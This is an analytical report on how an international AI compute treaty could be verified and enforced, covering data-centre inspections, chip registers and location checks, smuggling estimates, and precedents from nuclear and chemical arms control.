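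Inspectors could count a satellite's chips, check its monitoring equipment and seal its computing module on the ground before launch. The registering state could refuse a licence to any operator that would not admit them, and the state hosting the launch site would also have to consent to their presence. After launch, nobody could secretly add 500 chips to the satellite, as they could to a building. But if the monitoring equipment failed, inspectors could not visit the satellite to check it, so the treaty would have to specify in advance whether the operator must switch the satellite off.

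### Machines that reduce the need for visits

Inspectors would need fewer visits if equipment inside a data centre could prove what its chips had done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how this might work between governments that distrust each other. It assumes that developers can split training efficiently among small sites and that even military uses may need verification, so its methods should also work in easier conditions.

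The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but it lets someone check later that the data has not changed. As the chips run, the data centre sends the inspecting side commitments to the code, inputs and results, while the operator keeps the data itself. Security features already present in some AI chips could produce the commitments, as could new devices that record network traffic between machines.

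Later the operator sends the encrypted data to a second data centre that both sides have built and checked. Computers there confirm that the data matches the earlier commitments and run the inspecting side's tests, which might check whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit. Each side learns the result, and the computers then erase the data. Neither government sees the other's models or tests.

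Harack and colleagues also suggest human reviewers for cases that software cannot settle. A reviewer could look at secret material inside the joint centre and send out only a yes or no for each question. Because the reviewer would remember the material, they might have to accept limits on future employment or, in an extreme case, live for years in an isolated place. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most situations.

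In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that devices on the network cables of an existing data centre record its workloads, and that inspectors demand random samples for testing. The tests would take place inside the monitored facility so that confidential data never left it, even in encrypted form. Cankaya aims to keep the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The paper is a working draft that invites readers to find its mistakes, and no one has yet met these cost targets in practice.

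If the Chinese tenant's training data were in Malaysia, testing there would avoid the legal problem of sending the data to a third country. But Malaysia would then host both the machines under inspection and the machines used to check them, which might make China less willing to trust the result.

Both designs still require people to enter the building. Someone has to check that the monitoring devices are genuine, that no cable bypasses them and that nobody has replaced a chip. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre and what equipment they touch, perhaps with guards from different countries. The technology changes what inspectors need to see and should reduce how often they need to look. But it may place a heavier legal burden on the host, which would have to accept foreign equipment on its territory for years instead of a visit of a day or two.

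A sealed container might reduce the number of entries further. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect a small data centre built into a shipping container, fit it with monitors, and let its owner move it to a secret location. If the container lost contact for too long, the owner would have to bring it back for another inspection. The idea could suit armed forces and ships, but a satellite could not return for inspection. Repairs would also require opening the container, which breaks the seal. The servers in Microsoft's cylinder ran for two years with nobody inside, which is encouraging, but they were ordinary servers, and AI chips run hotter and fail often.

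The container might also reveal its location by accident. Harack and colleagues note that a government could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and see when the container's sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk. Harack and colleagues call the proposal highly speculative, and it seems best suited to sites that a government would otherwise refuse to include.

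### Whose law would govern a joint data centre

Harack and colleagues would put the joint centre in a state not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would control what went in and out, and either might reserve the right to erase the data or destroy the memory devices if it feared an attack. Harack and colleagues compare this control to an embassy's, but acknowledge that the host could still seize the site by force, keep out people and equipment, and monitor signals leaving it. Their report does not address the detailed politics.

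The host's law would apply by default, because the building would be on its territory. That would probably be acceptable for fire safety and employment, but not for the data. A local court might order the centre to preserve evidence just as one government exercised its right to erase it. A tax authority or a creditor might try to seize the machines. The parties would need an agreement with the host that made the premises and data inviolable, as in Luxembourg, and protected the right to erase.

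The nationality of the company running the centre would matter too. A US court could use the CLOUD Act to demand the data from an American company even if the centre were in Switzerland. The US government would have similar worries about a Chinese company. An international organisation with its own legal immunity would be a safer operator, especially if no single employee could decrypt the data. The parties could put disputes about the centre before an arbitration panel and leave ordinary crimes, such as an assault by a guard, to the host's courts.

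Putting centres in several countries would reduce each host's power to demand concessions by threatening to close its centre. But the parties would have to negotiate several agreements and protect each site against intelligence services with strong motives to break in. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but say that some of the security problems that must be solved have no publicly known robust solution. A treaty that depends on such a centre working would therefore be unwise.

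### A clause for the two sites

A treaty clause that opened the Singapore company's linked sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, with 500 chips each, might read as follows:

> Each member shall admit the agency's inspectors to any data centre that forms part of a covered system and is on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control, regardless of who owns or rents the building or the chips. Data centres form one system if they work on the same training run or if their operator has linked them to share work. If the system exceeds the treaty's threshold, this clause covers every site in it, however small. The agency shall give the host state 24 hours' notice. The host may send an escort but may not refuse or delay the visit. Once the agency has given notice, the operator may not move chips or delete records. Inspectors may count chips, read serial numbers, check monitoring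 equipment and see rental records. The operator may conceal other customers' data, but may not switch off the machines under inspection without the inspectors' agreement. The operator's home state shall order it to cooperate at every site, including those abroad. No member may place a data centre under another state's legal protection unless that state has accepted this clause.

Malaysia and Indonesia both have to sign the treaty, because only they can admit inspectors to their territory. If Malaysia signed alone, inspectors could see only the 500 chips there and a cable leading to Indonesia. Both countries would also need domestic laws binding the landlord and the operator, since a company could otherwise refuse entry on the grounds that it had never agreed to the treaty.

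Singapore's signature would not let inspectors into either building, but it would give them the company's combined records and require the company's head office to cooperate. Inspectors could count the chips and examine the rental records without China's signature, although having it would make the developer easier to question. Entry to either site would not require the United States or Taiwan to sign.

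If Indonesia were unwilling to open all its data centres under a full treaty, it could exchange diplomatic notes with the agency, as Britain did with the Soviet Union, and admit inspectors only to the room containing these 500 chips. The notes should identify the room by its address and the chips by their serial numbers. If they referred only to "the Singapore company's data centre", the company could end the inspectors' right of entry by selling the site.

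## Whether inspectors can find chips that have moved

A list of 500 serial numbers helps inspectors only while the chips stay in the room. If the Singapore company ships them elsewhere, inspectors will find empty racks and won't know where the chips went.

Every approach to scope depends on inspectors being able to find the chips. A duty that stays with a chip is hard to enforce if nobody can find it, as is a limit on training runs if nobody knows which machines could carry one out. A territorial mandate lets inspectors into every data centre in a country, but they can use it only for buildings they know about, as Iraq's hidden nuclear programme showed. The dispute is over whether inspectors are more likely to find chips by following them from the factory or by looking for the buildings that house them.

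### Counts, seals and sales records

The simplest method is for inspectors to visit a site and compare the chips' serial numbers with a register. This check proves that the chips were there that day. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal shows that someone has opened the rack, and a camera at the door can show when a server left, but not where it went.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries declare their data centres and keep a register of the AI chips inside. Inspectors would check that a random sample of those chips was still there, and cameras would monitor the chips if visits were too rare to catch a removal. Scher and Thiergart thought a register could be ready within a year. They saw the obstacle as political, because foreign inspectors would need access to the buildings.

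Custody records track chips from factory to site, with seller and buyer each reporting every sale. If a distributor reports selling 200 servers and the buyer reports receiving 150, inspectors know to ask both about the difference.

Nvidia usually sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to cloud companies and data centres. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that his company can see very little beyond its direct customers. He said the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in describing its supply chain as too complicated to track. A treaty could require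 every company in that chain to keep matching records, which would be hard for one manufacturer to impose.

Finding chips that have moved also depends on who does the inspecting. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections, but local sales staff at Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often carry them out, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026). Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Sales staff also have an interest in future sales, which international inspectors would not have.

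Informants can reveal a site that appears in no record. A bill that the US Senate passed in May 2026 would pay them between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such payments should work fairly well in companies where many people see the servers arrive, but would probably do less in a military programme whose staff risk prison for talking.

### Timing a signal

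Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity in the reply. The server measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

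Suppose a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and come back, so it spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

At the speed of light: 300,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,500 km

In optical fibre: 200,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,000 km

The chip is probably closer than that, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. But a circle of 1,000 kilometres around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so the result does not show whether Malaysia or Indonesia has to admit inspectors. It rules out mainland China, though, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, beyond the larger circle.

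Signal timing therefore suits an export ban better than a territorial treaty. Washington mostly wants to know whether a chip is in China, while a treaty agency needs to know which government is responsible for it. More servers would help, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, but it would still be hard to tell which side of some borders a chip is on. The Malaysian state of Johor is about a kilometre from Singapore, and an extra kilometre of fibre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip. Ordinary variation in network delays can easily be larger than that.

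A quick reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, switched off or in transit. The method works best when inspectors follow up by visiting the registered address of any chip that misses its check.

All this depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer as if it were the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand the most capable intelligence services, and in November 2024 they estimated that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate security processor, fitted beside existing chips, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

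### Following chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend searching for both data centres and chips, but relying mainly on the chips. A data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, so a government could probably hide one. If developers can spread a training run over 20 such sites, inspectors have to look for all 20. Searching for data centres also wastes effort. More than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors would often demand entry to sensitive government sites that had no AI chips. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

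Their argument is strongest for chips made after a treaty begins, because they knew of no central record of chips already in use. They thought searching for buildings might work if inspectors only had to find sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site can be before inspectors can no longer find it. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival. They sorted the policies in eight earlier proposals by whether they aim to stop violations at monitored sites, bring all new chips into such sites, or find existing chips elsewhere. They then asked whether each task would become impossible as the amount of computing power needed for a violation fell.

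They concluded that efforts to find hidden sites would fail first. The table gives their assessment for sites that nobody has tried to conceal, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would give the same performance).

| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly work | Show a large load, but not its purpose |
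| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | Unreliable | Cannot separate it from hospitals or cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fail | Fail |

The evidence for the limit of 10,000 is thin and comes mainly from one open analysis. In that analysis, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a determined government might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

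These sizes are far above the limits that some governments and researchers want to enforce. The US export rule applies from 758 H100s, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies from just over 16. Running at 40% of its theoretical peak, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A cluster of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would take 29 days.

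It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public sources had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They suggest that with more work, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. This is a good reason to begin an inventory with companies' purchase records and use satellites to look for the missing chips.

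Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about new chips. They consider tracking every chip from the factory technically sufficient because so few companies make them, and say inspectors would then have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. But they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty questions, which they say may cause problems before the technical limits do. Their system requires every chip to be in a monitored building, so every host state would have to consent.

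### How many chips have gone astray

No government has tried full tracking. Export controls are the nearest test, and many chips have escaped them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

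Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first added up the chips that indictments and press reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted this total for exaggerated or false allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the volume each might sell. The two methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

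The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and two million at 10%. About nine tenths of the export-side count also rests on two unproven allegations. One concerned Super Micro employees, and the other was based on the gap between the 136,000 processors Megaspeed had imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them did.

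Other estimates are similar but not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to the end of 2025 and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also drew on the CNAS model for its count of dealers. CNAS itself relied partly on 132 online listings in China and warned that their stock figures were probably unreliable.

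Customs data offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although two countries' trade figures can also differ because they classify or value goods differently. An inspectorate with both countries' figures could spot such a gap without visiting a building.

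Counting only documented shipments gives much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors moving along suspicious routes through Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS said its findings almost certainly understated the problem. Nvidia says the diversion in recent court cases amounts to less than 0.5% of controlled products. Both figures are closer to minimums than to estimates of the total, so they do not contradict Epoch AI's estimate.

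US prosecutors have brought about six smuggling cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which involved a ring in Texas and $160 million worth of chips. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026), so the government was relaxing its controls while prosecuting people for evading them. In the largest case, in March 2026, prosecutors accused people at Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company, and said that at least $510 million worth had reached China. That August, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million.

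These cases show that investigators can often reconstruct a chip's route from documents after it has gone. Recovering the chip is harder, because US officers have no authority in China and selling it there is legal. Finding it can also be difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that in October 2026 an Israeli security firm identified 32 banned Nvidia chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but could not tell where they were.

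### What Malaysia knows about its chips

Companies that export high-performance US chips from Malaysia must get a permit and must generally give 30 days' notice, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). But customs officers have no inventory to check those exports against. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for the importers' names.

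Malaysia's planned disclosure duty would cover chip imports and electricity use. Companies planning new sites would also have to name the operator and the location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The duty is not yet in force, and the government expects to bring a wider data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The duty would cover only processors under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An international agency relying on these disclosures would therefore have an incomplete list of large clusters.

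Electricity use is a poor measure of how many chips a site holds. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a newer B200 at 1,000 watts, so a reading of 350 kilowatts could come from 500 H100s or 350 B200s, even ignoring cooling and other equipment. The H100s would provide about 7.9 million TPP and the B200s about 12.6 million, so only the B200s would exceed the US threshold of 12 million. Chips also often run below their rated power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that officials would need to audit the hardware or track individual processors. The minister has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether anyone will inspect the sites.

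Even so, the plan would be much better than having no list. If a company declared 5,000 imported chips but its site used almost no electricity for six months, officials would have good reason to visit.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require technology that makes chips easier to find. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on advanced chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

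A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed to keep it in the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not when Eastland wrote on 4 December.

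Eastland describes the current requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which seems looser than the original text. A company might be able to comply with software that lists a customer's chips without independently verifying where they are. The original text would not cover chips already abroad unless someone re-exported or transferred them.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before chief executive Jensen Huang's public hearing, Nvidia said it would check sites after delivery and require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which shows US auditors which chips a customer has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software already covers more than 100,000 processors.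 That is a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

The customer installs Fleet Intelligence on its own servers, and the program sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program works with the H100's generation of chips but offers cryptographic proof of identity only on two newer generations. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or said exactly how it will verify location in an audit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that earlier versions estimated location partly from network delays, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. The program can alert Nvidia when a chip stops reporting, but someone still has to find out why it stopped.

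### Chips compared with plutonium

Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material. Chips are easier to count because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while a small loss of plutonium can be hard to distinguish from a measurement error.

Chips are much harder to detect than plutonium once they are no longer tracked in inventory records. Plutonium emits radiation and can leave traces on surfaces for years, whereas a chip stored in a warehouse emits nothing. Even a running chip is hard to distinguish from any other computer at a distance.

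AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so a lost chip is a temporary problem, unlike lost plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years. But inspectors also have less time to find the chip, because it may have done most of its useful work before they find it.

Nuclear and chip inspections differ most in the number of items they would have to track. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. A chip register would have to cover more than 20 million items, and a 1% error would leave some 200,000 unaccounted for, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. The register would also grow quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year.

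### What each method could support, and a test

| Method | What it can establish | Mandates it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, seals and cameras | Declared chips are still at a declared site | Territorial mandates and duties attached to the chip |
| Custody records | Who last held a missing chip | Duties attached to the chip, supplier controls |
| Signal timing | A working chip is within a certain distance | Supplier bans on particular countries, with visits for silent chips |
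| Satellite and electricity data | A very large undeclared site may exist | Territorial mandates limited to very large sites |
| Informants | A record is false or a site is hidden | All of them |

To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors would also need operators' records or monitoring equipment to measure the work.

A blind trial could settle much of the dispute over whether to track chips or search for buildings. Suppose Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia agreed to host one, and cloud companies volunteered 10,000 registered chips at 20 sites. An independent team would move some of the chips without telling the inspectors. It would also leave several working data centres of different sizes off the declared list, with their owners' consent.

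One group of inspectors would use only the register, custody records and signal timing, and another would use only satellite images, electricity data and interviews. The organisers would record how many moved chips and undeclared sites each group found, how long it took, and how often it raised a false alarm. If a group found the chips in all of 59 moves, the organisers could be about 95% confident that its methods would miss fewer than one in 20 similar moves. Volunteers would be easier to catch than a hostile government, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

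If the second group reliably found undeclared sites with 1,000 chips, a territorial mandate could work without a worldwide register. If it found only sites with 10,000 or more, a treaty with a lower threshold would need the register. Some of the moves should be between Singapore and Johor, where signal timing is least likely to show that a chip has crossed a border.

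## What can be done about states that do not join

Inspectors with good records might trace 500 missing chips to a data centre in a country outside the treaty, but they would still have no right to enter it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on such an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing.

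A rule can also bind states outside a treaty if it becomes customary law, which happens when states follow it widely and out of a sense of legal duty. That is unlikely to help soon, since few if any states limit the size of training runs even at home. In its 1986 judgment on US actions against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. A country that stayed outside a compute treaty and trained an enormous model would therefore probably not violate international law.

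The people most afraid of advanced AI argue that a single country outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint, so members must be able to stop it. Critics object that a few powerful states would be making rules for governments that had no say in them. Both sides can accept that members may choose whom they trade with, but they disagree about how much further members may go.

### Selling only to states that accept inspection

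Members can supply compute only to states that accept inspection, though an outsider can still refuse both the compute and the inspection. Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked this way since 1970, but it requires inspection only of the nuclear material involved in a sale, so a customer could keep its other reactors closed to inspectors.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members tightened their rules, agreeing to sell reactors, fuel and specialised equipment to a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if it accepted comprehensive safeguards.

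There is some evidence that this demand worked. Argentina and Brazil had resisted comprehensive safeguards for two decades but agreed to them in December 1991, after Germany, which had sold reactors to both, said it would require them. However, civilian governments had by then replaced military rule in both countries, and the two had already agreed to inspect each other, so it is hard to say how much the threat of losing supply contributed.

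India shows how such a condition can fail. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the American-built reactors at Tarapur after Congress made comprehensive safeguards a condition of export in 1978. France took over the supply, followed later by China and Russia. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its safeguards rule at Washington's urging. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards but kept the other eight and its weapons programme closed to inspectors. Members of a compute treaty would face the same temptation to make exceptions for any outsider that was a big enough customer or a useful enough ally.

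The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-members more tightly for more dangerous chemicals. Members may not transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as nerve agents, to a non-member. Since April 2000, the convention has also barred members from trading a second group of chemicals with non-members. A third group, which industry uses in large quantities, may still go to a non-member if its government certifies who will use the chemicals and for what, and promises that they will not be re-exported.

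Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention has grown from 87 states in 1997 to 193. Its limits on chemical trade with non-members probably encouraged countries with large chemical industries to join, though most had other reasons too. Egypt and Israel have still not joined, for reasons that have more to do with each other and their neighbours than with trade.

A compute treaty could copy these groups by reserving the newest chips for members and letting older ones go to outsiders with a certificate. The ban on buying may be even more useful. If members forbade their companies to rent computing power in non-member states, a data centre there would lose foreign customers as well as suppliers. That would hurt even an operator with a large stock of chips, but it would do little about a government that trained models for its own use.

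Taiwan could probably not join a treaty under UN auspices because most governments do not recognise it as a state. A strict ban on trade with non-members would then cut members off from the island that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Despite Taiwan's status, the IAEA has inspected its nuclear plants for half a century under older agreements, one of which also includes the United States. A compute treaty would need a similar arrangement from the start, and China would have to tolerate it.

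### Inspections imposed on Iraq

The UN Security Council can bind a state that refuses to join an inspection regime. Even this power rests on consent, because UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. To compel a state, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It then needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

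The Council used this power against Iraq after the Gulf War. Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material usable in nuclear weapons. The IAEA handled the nuclear work and a new UN commission handled the rest. Both could name sites for inspection that Iraq had not declared. The trade embargo would stay until Iraq complied.

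Iraq accepted the terms but still obstructed the inspectors. In September 1991, when a team found documents about the nuclear weapons programme, Iraqi forces kept it in a Baghdad car park for four days. Even so, over the following years inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and dismantled the hidden nuclear programme.

In March 1996 the Security Council passed Resolution 1051, which covered Iraq's imports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Iraq and the exporting country's government each had to notify the inspectors of every purchase. Inspectors could then examine the goods on arrival or at the factory that used them. This system resembles a chip register combined with a right of entry, and Iraq could not avoid it by declining to sign. A similar resolution on chips would let inspectors compare the importer's and exporter's reports of every shipment and trace the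 servers to where they are installed.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led survey found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. This is good evidence that imposed inspections can disarm a state. But the inspections did not convince the governments that invaded that Iraq had disarmed.

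Iraq also differed from any likely target of a compute treaty. Its army had just lost a war, its oil exports were under embargo, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council briefly agreed. Iraq had some reason to distrust the inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. A government forced to admit inspectors to its data centres would similarly fear that the inspections would be used to spy on its models.

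### Ships bound for North Korea

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council could not get inspectors into the country, so since 2016 it has required every state to inspect all cargo to or from North Korea that passes through its territory, including ports and airports.

The rule is weaker at sea. Resolution 2375 of 2017 calls on states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas, but only with the consent of the flag state. A flag state that refuses must order the ship to a convenient port for inspection. If it does neither, the Council's sanctions committee can blacklist the ship, but the resolution does not authorize anyone to board it. An early US draft would have allowed force against certain ships, but the US dropped that provision after Russia and China objected.

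Evaders of the UN sanctions on North Korea adapted by transferring cargo between ships at sea. The Security Council's panel of experts repeatedly reported that North Korea was importing far more refined oil than the annual limit of 500,000 barrels. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, which ended the UN's main source of independent reports on the sanctions. Chips would be easier to smuggle than oil, since a few containers can hold thousands of them and aircraft can also carry them.

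The cargo rules probably made North Korea's weapons programme slower and more expensive. They did not stop it, although almost every government was legally bound to apply them.

### Force without the Council's approval

A group of powerful states could act alone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would authorise sabotage and, as a last resort, attacks on data centres. They justify this by how quickly others could catch up. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. They also think many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that governments would never tolerate such a risk from a nuclear plant.

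They expect persuasion to be the main way of bringing states in. A coalition led by the two countries could offer security and access to computing power for permitted uses, then impose sanctions on reluctant states, and use force only against the few that still refused. If the estimate of a couple of years is roughly right, the coalition would have time to try the milder measures first. Cutting an outsider off from new chips should lengthen that time.

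Economic pressure is mostly lawful. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the US trade embargo and aid cuts did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although a separate trade treaty may forbid such measures. The UN Charter forbids force except with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also claim a right to strike first against an imminent attack. But a training run is not an attack, and an attack by a model that does not yet exist is hardly imminent.

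Threatening force to make a state join could undermine the treaty, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter.

Coercion has sometimes brought a state into an inspection regime. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. The threat reduced Syria's arsenal but did not secure compliance. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had carried out further chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018.

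Attacks on nuclear sites have tended to make inspection harder. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put more effort into a secret programme, which inspectors missed until 1991. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre might delay a training run by months, but the developer could keep a copy of the model elsewhere and would be much less likely to admit an inspector afterwards.

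### Whether Washington and Beijing would open their own data centres

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to accept safeguards, but all five do so under "voluntary-offer" agreements. Each government lists the facilities that the IAEA may inspect and can remove them from the list, and the agency selects a few. The United States made its offer in 1967, partly because West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden only their own nuclear industries. These inspections impose some of the same inconvenience on the nuclear-weapon states, but they are not designed to limit their arsenals.

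Copying this arrangement would do more damage to a compute treaty. Everyone knew that the five states had nuclear weapons, and safeguards were meant to stop others from making them. A limit on training runs is supposed to apply to all developers, and the largest runs are mainly in the United States and China. By the industry estimate that Richardson and colleagues used, the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity, so a voluntary offer would let the US government leave more than half of the relevant hardware off its list.

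The evidence is mixed on whether the two countries would accept equal terms. Both admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives all its members the same duties. But the 1998 US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. The convention contains neither exception. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it would put national security and business secrets at risk.

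China has refused to join talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. It could make the same argument about AI chips as long as it has fewer of them.

The checks that the US government is arranging at home are very different from foreign inspection. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies choose the auditors, who examine models rather than chips.

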